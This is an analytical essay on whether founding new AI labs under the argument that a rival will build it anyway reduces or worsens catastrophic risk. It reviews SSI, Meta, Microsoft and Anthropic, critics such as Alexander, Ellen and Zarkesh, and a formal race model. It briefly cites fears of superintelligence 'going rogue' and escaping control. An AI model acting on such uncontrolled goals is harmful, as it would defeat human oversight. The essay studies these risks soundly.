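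It is also less clear than in 2015 that Musk would handle the technology better than the people he feared. When his lawyers wanted to talk about extinction at the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025 Musk still thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, but he said he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

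In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz concludes that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent, and that Musk now argues that China will otherwise win. If this critic's summary of a long interview is fair, Musk now holds an opinion close to the one he attributed to Page.

### Safe Superintelligence: speed without customers

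Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company under different circumstances. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that nobody yet had a way to control a potentially superintelligent AI or stop it "going rogue", as Hagy reported. That November he and three other members of OpenAI's six-person board, which had full legal control of the lab, fired Altman. Investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. Within days they had prevailed, and Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing (Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*).

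In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their short founding statement, on the company's website, mentions no rival. They wrote that "Superintelligence is within reach" and that their lab would have "one goal and one product". They planned to make AI more capable "as fast as possible" but to keep safety in front throughout, so that they could "scale in peace". They said their business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

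The founders' written case is simply that a safe superintelligence would be a good thing to build. This differs from the rival-will-build-it argument, even with the race removed, because they did not quite assert that superintelligence was inevitable. They wrote that it is within reach, which is a claim about what is possible and would be just as good a reason to start if no other lab were close. They may well have thought that others would build an unsafe one, since Sutskever had spent years at OpenAI worrying about Google, but they didn't base their case for the lab on that.

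They gave up competing for customers but still meant to work at the speed of a race. They promised to go only as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead, which is a stricter promise than most labs have made. However, they gave no measure of safety and named nobody outside the lab to judge whether it was ahead.

Safe Superintelligence's founders asserted more strongly than any other founders here that their lab would stay different from its rivals. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that they had not explained how the lab would pay its bills or earn its investors a return. For two years, the lab relied on investors being willing to wait. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 while telling Reuters that a product was probably a few years away, according to *The Verge*'s article *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*. By the following spring, investors valued it at $30 billion,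 though it had about 20 employees and no revenue, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe Superintelligence Inc*.

In July 2026, the chip maker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in SSI, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The lab announced, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Sutskever had similarly turned to scale at OpenAI in 2017.

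Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about $5 billion and suggests the lab will probably spend much of it on Nvidia's processors. It lists Alphabet, Google's parent, among the other investors, some of whom were reportedly pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said in August that the first model was days away.

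Sutskever's lab had released no model, product or paper by 14 November, 29 months after its founding, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026), which puts the chance of any public release or announcement before the end of the year at 3%. So Sutskever has kept his promise not to chase the market, while rivals brought out new models every few months. This is the best evidence from any of these labs that a founder can raise billions and still refuse to sell anything. But the promise has not yet faced a hard test, because investors have been willing to fund the lab and it has not had to choose between a valuable model and a cautious one.

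Sutskever has also softened the plan. FutureSearch recounts that in November 2025 he acknowledged that even a "straight shot" to superintelligence would probably involve a gradual release, so that the world could see powerful AI before the end point. OpenAI has long defended its own releases in much the same way.

A lab that publishes nothing gives its rivals no safety methods to adopt and no example to follow, a problem the founding statement does not address. This puts *b* close to zero, so the case for the lab depends almost entirely on *q*. Safe Superintelligence will have done little good unless it builds superintelligence first, and even then everyone else will have to take its word that safety stayed ahead of capabilities.

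### When the rival is a country or a concentration of power

The founders of Mistral, in Paris, were mainly worried about dependence on American companies. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta. In a 2023 memo to investors, they argued that a few American companies were coming to dominate the field with closed models and that Europe had no serious contender. Their argument has the same form as the rival-will-build-it argument, but without the fear of catastrophe. Mensch has dismissed talk of AGI as something close to religion. A founder who thinks that way hardly needs the net-effect premise, because he doesn't see faster progress as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

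Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build AI that writes software. They took up the argument in October 2025, after raising $2 billion, when they presented the company as America's answer to Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Laskin told *TechCrunch* that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen were a wake-up call, because if America didn't respond, someone else would set the world's standard. The inevitability premise is strongest here, because the rival's models were already on people's computers. The founders also warned that a handful of closed labs could come to control AI, a concern that applied to OpenAI and Anthropic too.

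Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and recruited Gross from Safe Superintelligence. In a letter the next month, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight. He warned that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would put it in the hands of individuals. Altman had appealed to "individual empowerment" in 2015, and Zuckerberg was now using the same idea against labs like Altman's. He asserted inevitability, a worse rival and leverage, since he thought few companies had the resources and reach to do the job. He said much less about what would keep Meta, which earns its money from advertising, acting in individuals' interests.

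Microsoft came closest to rejecting the argument, though it was still another very rich company setting out to build superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced a superintelligence team there in November 2025, soon after a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and did not name a rival that Microsoft had to beat. He proposed systems with limited autonomy, often built for particular fields such as medicine, that people could keep under control. This was a promise to build a different kind of AI, which is easier to check than a promise to be careful.

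Some of the newest labs don't rely on the argument. Yann LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence because he thinks that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that another approach can. He has long thought that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. His company began raising money around the turn of 2026. Humans& launched in January 2026, and its founders, who include former Anthropic and xAI staff, want AI that helps people work together instead of replacing them. Both companies are betting that the leading labs are building the wrong thing, and founders can have that reason to start a lab without believing that a dangerous rival is about to win.

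The rival that founders fear changes from one lab to the next, and a lab founded as the safe alternative often becomes the danger that later founders cite. Anthropic's and xAI's founders saw OpenAI this way, and Zuckerberg and Reflection's founders saw it as part of a wider group. If these founders judged their rivals correctly, the premise that a new lab will stay different has a poor record. But they had an interest in judging harshly, since they had to justify starting a new lab, and they found different faults. Musk complained of secrecy and profit, Amodei of a lack of caution and candour, and Zuckerberg of a plan to centralise power. A lab can fail by one of these standards and still meet another. Even so, founders who argue that an earlier lab went wrong need to explain what will stop their own from doing the same, and most of them offered good intentions or a form of ownership that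 could change.

| Year | Lab | Rival or danger named | Premises asserted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mistral | Dominant American companies | Worse rival and leverage, as a matter of independence | Founders' investor memo |
| 2023 | xAI | Google; OpenAI with Microsoft | The first four; net effect only through the benefits of competition | Hawley |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | None | Staying different | Safe Superintelligence |
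| 2025 | Reflection AI (new mission) | Chinese open models; closed labs | Inevitability, worse rival, leverage | Laskin in *TechCrunch* |
| 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unnamed labs that would centralise AI | Inevitability, worse rival, leverage | Zuckerberg's letter |
| 2025 | Microsoft's superintelligence team | None | Staying different | Suleyman's essay |

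## The charge that each new lab speeds up the race

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which attacked the lab's plan to spread AI widely. It opens with a parable set in the 1920s. Some people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a badly built bomb destroys the hemisphere it is in, and both hemispheres are gone within a week.

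Alexander then described AI as a race between Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good will test a system for as long as it takes to be sure of it, while Dr Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr Good, making the race unfair. Dr Good loses that advantage if he publishes his work, because Dr Amoral can download it and skip the tests.

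A faster race is most worrying if AI could go very quickly from well below human ability to far above it (a "hard takeoff") and if powerful AI is hard to control. Alexander granted that if progress was slow and control was easy, OpenAI's plan would be a useful guard against monopoly. But he thought Google running the world was a much smaller evil than extinction, and that the founders needed "a much stronger case" for accepting more risk of extinction to reduce the risk of monopoly.

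He was objecting to giving AI away, which is different from starting another lab. People in the field had told him that several teams were already rushing ahead, so he did not blame OpenAI for starting the race. He thought OpenAI's plan looked like "an act of desperation" by a Dr Good who needed a gamble to keep up. Still, a founder who joins a race already under way needs some reason to think that another competitor will make it less intense.

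The essay reached OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that an unnamed correspondent sent Musk the link and warned that open-sourcing AI is no panacea and may increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly and accepted much of it. He wrote that OpenAI ought "to start being less open" as powerful AI came nearer. Its name, he explained, was a promise that everyone would benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

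That is a reasonable answer to the essay, provided the lab can tell when to stop publishing and has not already given away most of what its rivals need. It doesn't address the possibility that a rich new lab would speed up the others even if it published nothing. Sutskever's reason for openness, that it attracted recruits, was also a competitive one.

### How an extra lab can add danger

Critics have since turned Alexander's worry about openness into an argument against the net-effect premise, the claim that a lab's entry removes more danger than it adds by speeding up the race. Entry could add danger in several ways, and a lab that avoids one may still add danger in the others.

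A new lab has to hire people and raise money. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. High pay draws talented people into the field from other work, and large investments in one lab encourage investors to back another. A new lab might increase the danger even if it brought no new money into the field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

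A lab can also show its rivals what works. Publishing a method does this most directly, but a successful product may be enough, because a company will spend more on attempting something it knows is possible. In a LessWrong discussion, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one commenter argued that OpenAI had made the methods behind its GPT models public knowledge, which brought new developers into the race and opened up profits that would attract investment. The commenter admitted this would presumably have happened eventually, but blamed OpenAI for making it happen sooner.

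Another participant suggested that an early demonstration might be safer. If DeepMind, with its greater resources, had been the first to discover what large language models could do, there might have been less time between learning what AGI would look like and having it. This is a good objection, because a small lab that reveals a promising method early gives everyone more warning, including regulators and safety researchers. But the warning helps only if people use the extra time for something other than copying the method, and competitors are usually the quickest to respond.

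Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI labs, has made this charge at length against Anthropic's founders, whom he calls "moderate accelerationists". In his account, they sped up AI twice, first by rapidly enlarging OpenAI's language models and publishing research that showed how well this worked, and then by starting a safety-minded company that competed on capability. He believes each step brought powerful AI so much closer that no later safety work could make up for it. He also rejects the claim that someone else would soon have done the same, arguing that other companies were not then willing to build on that scale.

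Ellen says that he is making a one-sided case and leaves out much of the good Anthropic has done. His two accusations need different evidence. The first, about what the founders did at OpenAI, bears on their judgement and on how far to believe their claim that AI was coming anyway. But they would have done those things whether or not they later left, so they can't count as harm done by founding Anthropic. Only the second accusation bears on whether founding Anthropic did harm, and to support it Ellen has to show that OpenAI and Google would have moved more slowly with one competitor fewer.

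A new lab might speed up the race because it gives its rivals a motive to hurry as well as a method. A company that could have spent six months testing a model may release it sooner if a competitor is about to take its customers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players in a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players were not running companies, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real lab. Players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, so a careful lab might encourage care in others, especially if it wasn't pulling ahead.

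The founding argument also gives engineers who fear AI, and might otherwise have stayed away, a reason to join a lab, and the approval of other people who worry about AI makes the decision easier. Ellen complains that the safety community steered talented engineers and wealthy investors towards Anthropic. Some of those recruits do safety research, but others make the models more capable. Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, joined largely because he believed in the company's altruism, and began by training models to use computers.

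A defender could say that these people make the lab more careful from inside. That is plausible, since staff who worry about AI are more likely to object to a dangerous release or resign over it. But they help build the models every day and may get few chances to stop a release.

The last of these harms is to cooperation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to human survival, said on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He considered everything else its founders had done in their lives "a rounding error" compared with that harm.

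In the LessWrong discussion of his remarks, one commenter defended him, arguing that there were now two leading labs instead of one, and that two are much harder to coordinate. The commenter added that OpenAI had popularised the idea that developers should publish everything, which would put pressure on a cautious lab to share a dangerous discovery. Others were sceptical. One doubted that the labs would have cooperated much in those six years without OpenAI. Another had long assumed that the race was already out of control and that nobody knew all the competitors.

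Yudkowsky's claim is hard to assess because it rests on cooperation that had barely begun. The best evidence for it is probably the DeepMind safety board. Musk and Hoffman attended its meeting shortly before they backed OpenAI. One meeting is weak evidence that the field would have stayed united while AI became enormously profitable. It is somewhat better evidence that founding a rival can end existing cooperation, since Hassabis felt betrayed.

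### Zarkesh on the incentive to distrust

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team working on its internal research infrastructure. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He then talked to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He published his letter to his former colleagues on 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

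He believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he worries that people who sincerely believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good will see "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and will find it easier to compromise on safety in order to stay there. He was disturbed by how hard it was for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind.

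Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He says safety policies, including Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, also gave way to competition.

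He accuses Anthropic of speeding up the race by advancing the frontier with its own models and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He says it also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation). He is more concerned, though, that the company's hostile view of competitors and of China has held back cooperation within America and between countries.

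The letter connects the two complaints. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and Zarkesh argues that this gives it an institutional incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI. The more charitable it becomes towards them, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". He found the same incentive in himself, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it painful to suspect that their work does harm. That suspicion became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns.

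Some competitors now express similar concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing towards self-improving AI risky and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Under the rival-will-build-it argument, such statements ought to make Anthropic less keen to stay ahead. If a lab's opinion of its rivals never improves, whatever they say or do, Zarkesh has good reason to suspect that the opinion serves another purpose.

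Zarkesh applies this to the debate about slowing AI down, where any agreement would need some trust between the labs. In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses without any assurance that others would do the same, and he calls this "a true olive branch". He acknowledges that pretraining loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may have preferred a measure that suits its own competitive position. But he expects reasonable objections to every possible measure, and he doubts that Anthropic could tell its honest objections from its self-interested ones.

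According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he ends the letter by asking Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, as two people who happen to be in a position to shape the future. He thinks it was dismissive of Amodei to give OpenAI's disclosure a single sentence, and argues that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. He accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI. He also urges his former colleagues to meet people at other companies.

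Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and the precedents it has set for transparency. He also lists sacrifices it has made alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He even thinks Anthropic can now do great good, and that the case for its existence no longer depends on a pessimistic view of its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment, Faisal reported in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026).

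An incentive to believe something does not make it false. Anthropic may have good reason to distrust OpenAI, and Amodei has pointed to real incidents. Someone who has given up a job at Anthropic also has an incentive to believe that leaving was right. The letter offers little evidence of how much Anthropic sped anyone up. But it does show that a lab's own opinion of its rivals is poor evidence for the worse-rival premise, because the lab has a lot to lose by changing its mind. Outsiders with no lab to defend should compare the lab with its rivals.

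Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»* reports his view that people at Anthropic understand the risks better than people at OpenAI do, and that this has trapped them. In his account, they accept the rival-will-build-it argument and so think the company has to carry on. Everyone sees that the race is dangerous but thinks they cannot be the first to stop. Coxon argues that the decision should not belong to a private company. That objection would hold even if Anthropic judged its rivals perfectly.

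### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI was founded, puts several of these worries into a simple model. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

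Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The largest possible gap in capability between teams is *μ*. When *μ* is small, a team can gain more by dropping its precautions than by being more capable.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win. It also makes its own AI a little more dangerous, but that matters only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Adding teams therefore leaves the benefit of cutting corners unchanged and reduces the expected cost. The teams settle at a safety level of

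*μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams are less hostile and *e* is 0.5, it is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so doubling either has the same effect. People who found a lab because they fear a rival will win increase the number of teams, and may well increase the enmity too. To make safe AI more likely, Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing both, by encouraging groups to merge and building trust between them.

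The result that more teams raise the risk has exceptions. If capability matters enough, every team is already completely safe, and adding another may change nothing. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the formula for that case gives a risk of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. When capability matters less, extra teams raise the risk in that case too.

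A more surprising result of the model is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity (*e*) at 1 and *μ* at 2, there is no risk if nobody knows anything about capabilities. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if everybody knows everything. The leader cuts corners when it knows that a rival is close behind. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, but when both enmity and *μ* are low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.

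This result, which seems to count against disclosures like OpenAI's, depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. When luck also affects the outcome, as in the model in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that find they are far apart have less reason to compete. A newer model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also suggests that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can hinder agreements. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous between hostile labs with similar capabilities and no agreement, but they may need it to reach one.

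The other assumptions matter more for judging the labs' founders. All the teams in the model have the same preferences and would behave identically in the same position, so nobody can found a more careful lab. A team can't improve its rivals' safety, and the date AI arrives is not a factor. Only the winner's AI can do harm. The model therefore supports the limited conclusion that adding a lab *like the others* usually makes a race more dangerous. A founder who replies that the new lab is different needs to say why competition would not affect it in the same way, because a team's precautions in the model depend on how close its rivals are and how much it fears them.

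The number of existing competitors is also unclear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. One more would hardly matter if all 72 had a real chance, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model, and going from two or three serious competitors to four is a large change. Each additional lab also raises the risk that one of them will go ahead with something the others consider unsafe, and so decide for everyone. This can happen even if every lab means well, because careful people disagree about what is safe.

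### How much extra haste would cancel the benefit

The earlier inequality, *q* × (*R* − *C*) + *b* > *s*, can include the careful lab that the race model lacks. The left side is the risk that the lab's entry removes, and *s* is the risk it adds by making everyone hurry.

In a purely illustrative case, the rival would bring a 20% risk (*R*) and the new lab a 12% risk (*C*). The new lab has a one in four chance of leading (*q*) and no influence on anyone else, so *b* is zero. Without any extra haste, its entry would lower the overall risk by a quarter of the eight-point difference, from 20% to 18%. Entry makes the world more dangerous if the extra haste adds more than two points to that 18%, an increase of only one ninth.

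The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Case | *q* | *R* | *C* | *b* | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% | 20% | 12% | 0 | 2 points |
| The rival becomes more careful | 25% | 14% | 12% | 0 | 0.5 points |
| The new lab becomes less careful | 25% | 20% | 18% | 0 | 0.5 points |
| The new lab is less likely to lead | 10% | 20% | 12% | 0 | 0.8 points |
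| Rivals adopt some of its safety work | 25% | 20% | 12% | 1 point | 3 points |

The second row shows why Zarkesh thinks a lab has so much to lose by trusting its competitors. A modest improvement in the rival cuts the case for entry by three quarters, even though the new lab is just as careful as before. Anthropic relies on the case in the last row when it talks of a race to the top. A lab that influences its rivals enough could be worth founding even if it has little chance of leading.

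Later labs are harder to justify. If a third lab enters with the same 12% risk as the second, half of its chance of leading may come from the second lab instead of the original rival. Replacing one lab with another that is equally risky doesn't reduce the danger, so the benefit falls from two points to one. The pressure can also accumulate with each new lab, even though only one can lead. Founders are likely to overlook this if they compare their own lab only with the competitors they trust least, as Musk did in 2023.

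The arithmetic does not settle whether any real lab failed the test, because nobody in this dispute has a good estimate of *s*. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Even if he is right, estimating the added risk requires knowing what people would have done with that time. The founders, who proposed to take the risk, have not published an estimate either.

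### Sincere fear and the charge of pretext

Many people make the more cynical charge that AI companies talk about catastrophe because doing so benefits them. Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, wrote that fear of the technology had become "the cover for creating a shield from scrutiny". He cited Sutskever's January 2016 email as proof that the founders never meant OpenAI to be truly open. He is right that they privately planned to share less than their public statements implied. But the email is weak evidence that the fear was a cover, because Sutskever wrote it privately, in reply to a warning about safety, when OpenAI had no product to shield.

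This charge is quite different from the case against the net-effect premise. Zarkesh, Yudkowsky and Ellen think the danger is real and that the labs have increased it. Someone who thinks the danger is a marketing invention can object to the labs for many other reasons, but cannot accuse them of bringing catastrophe closer.

In October, Alexander (2026) replied to the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishing several versions of their claim. In some, companies talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful or to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular version, they want rules that only a few large companies can meet.

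Alexander answered first that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Several people have also made large sacrifices by leaving the labs to warn about AI, including Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. His second answer was that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander added that the warnings would make an incredibly dumb corporate plot.

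The second answer is the strongest, because nobody could have invented a fear in 2013 to sell a product that didn't exist until a decade later. It refutes the claim that the founders made the danger up, but it is less effective against the milder charge that a company with a sincere fear will still favour the rules that happen to help it. That charge doesn't require a plot, and it is close to what Zarkesh describes.

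Sincerity doesn't support the net-effect premise either. Alexander quotes Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, saying in 2017 that he hoped to get the organisations building AI to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which safety would be neglected. That year Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. So Amodei had understood the danger of a race, and had tried to prevent one, years before he started a competitor in 2021 and added another lab that would have to cooperate.

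## What the record shows about the labs' effect on the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was teasing a critic, and nobody can really compare one man's influence with everyone else's. DeepMind might have found another backer. Altman also had his own reasons for wanting a lab, but he knew what had persuaded him. If fear of AI drew founders and investors into the field, the market would not simply have brought them in anyway, so the inevitability premise is harder to take for granted.

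### How GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew

The best-documented case of a safety-minded group speeding up AI began as safety research. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams at OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do backflips by having people choose the better of two attempts. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system on people's preferences when nobody can write down exactly what they want. Amodei hoped to use it on a system that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. That required a good language model, and his colleague Alec Radford had just built a small one, GPT-1.

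In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how the two men joined forces. Their teams trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money from Microsoft, where Bill Gates was the last holdout against investing. A robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube had not impressed him, because he wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 some researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the $1 billion deal to go through.

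Microsoft then supplied a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single model, at a time when an experiment on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues preferred to increase the scale gradually. Amodei accepted that bigger models might worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned of with GPT-2. But in Hao's account, he concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and delay releasing the result, because a longer lead over less careful developers would give it time to make the model safe. Several years later, he also used the argument that a rival will build it anyway to defend a company.

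GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's future founders had already published scaling laws that let any competitor estimate how much a bigger model would improve.

Competitors noticed, and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model. DeepMind gave more resources to language models. Researchers at Meta asked for the same, but their managers weren't interested. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu in China added large models to their existing research without dropping much else.

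### Would Google have done it?

Google had most of what it needed to build GPT-3 first. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, in 2017. In 2018 they published BERT, a language model that Google soon used in its search engine. Google also designed its own AI chips and had far more money than OpenAI.

Hao nevertheless concludes that no other company or investor put unlimited sums into scaling until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody in China would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without clearly explaining what it was for. Remmelt Ellen, relying on her history, guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier.

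DeepMind published a larger model than GPT-3 in December 2021, and in April 2022 Google published one with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Both came before ChatGPT, so some of OpenAI's rivals were already spending heavily by then. But they came 19 and 23 months after GPT-3, and both companies had its example to follow. Papers appear some time after the training they describe, so the real gap was probably shorter. Even so, there is little reason to think Google would have moved faster without the example. If OpenAI had never scaled up its models, it seems likely that its rivals would have taken at least a year longer to build models this large, and possibly several years longer.

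The other main reason to think GPT-3 was coming anyway is the growth of computing power. In 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, showed that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown exponentially since 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. DeepMind did the largest run in their data, to train a Go-playing program. These findings are good evidence that AI would have kept advancing without OpenAI.

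The growth in computation is weaker evidence that the race would have moved as fast without the labs. By Anthropic's figures, computation for the largest models was doubling about seven times as fast as Moore's law, the rule of thumb for improvements in computer chips, so better chips alone could explain only a small part of the growth. Most of it came from organisations deciding to spend more, and OpenAI made several of the boldest of those decisions after 2018. Without them, GPT-3 would still have become cheaper to build every year, until a more cautious organisation could afford it.

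The inference that OpenAI sped up the race is therefore fairly strong, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It counts against the founding of OpenAI and the judgement of the people who left to start Anthropic. It is not evidence about whether Anthropic itself did harm, since all of this happened before Anthropic existed.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's effect on the race is easiest to study in 2022, when it had a chatbot and chose not to release it. Anthropic says it trained the first Claude that spring. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo describes a company of about fifty people in awe of what they had made. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, but he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He kept Claude inside the company for safety testing.

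Amodei has since given a similar account. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build these systems safely, NDTV reported. He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Perrigo thinks it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

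Anthropic gave all these explanations after ChatGPT had made the decision look noble. In the earliest, from March 2023, the company cited only its priority on safety research, though in the same passage it expressed a wish not to speed up AI and to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. Still, it had an obvious interest in releasing Claude and didn't, which supports the staying-different premise better than a statement of values would.

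OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision. A June 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Inside Retail, attributed the timing to rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. OpenAI already had two similar projects, a "super-assistant" and a chat interface that its co-founder John Schulman was developing. Its managers had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. When the rumours reached Altman in mid-November 2022, he told his staff to drop that timetable and produce a chatbot immediately. One person recalled that they suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks".

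ChatGPT came out on 30 November. OpenAI's staff expected little from it and called it a "low key research preview", according to an article in the Barrington Hills Observer (2023). It attracted millions of users. Google's managers declared a "code red", and in April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google Brain to build the Gemini models. Meta also changed course, and Chinese investors began funding very large models.

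Both sides of the dispute can use this episode, because they compare what happened with different alternatives.

Anthropic's defenders compare the delay with the alternative of releasing Claude that summer. Anthropic would then probably have started the chatbot race itself, about three months before it actually began. In 2023, while on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner co-wrote a paper that treated the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that shows a company's commitment because an uncommitted company would not take it. The paper contrasted the delay with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused, and it reportedly angered Altman.

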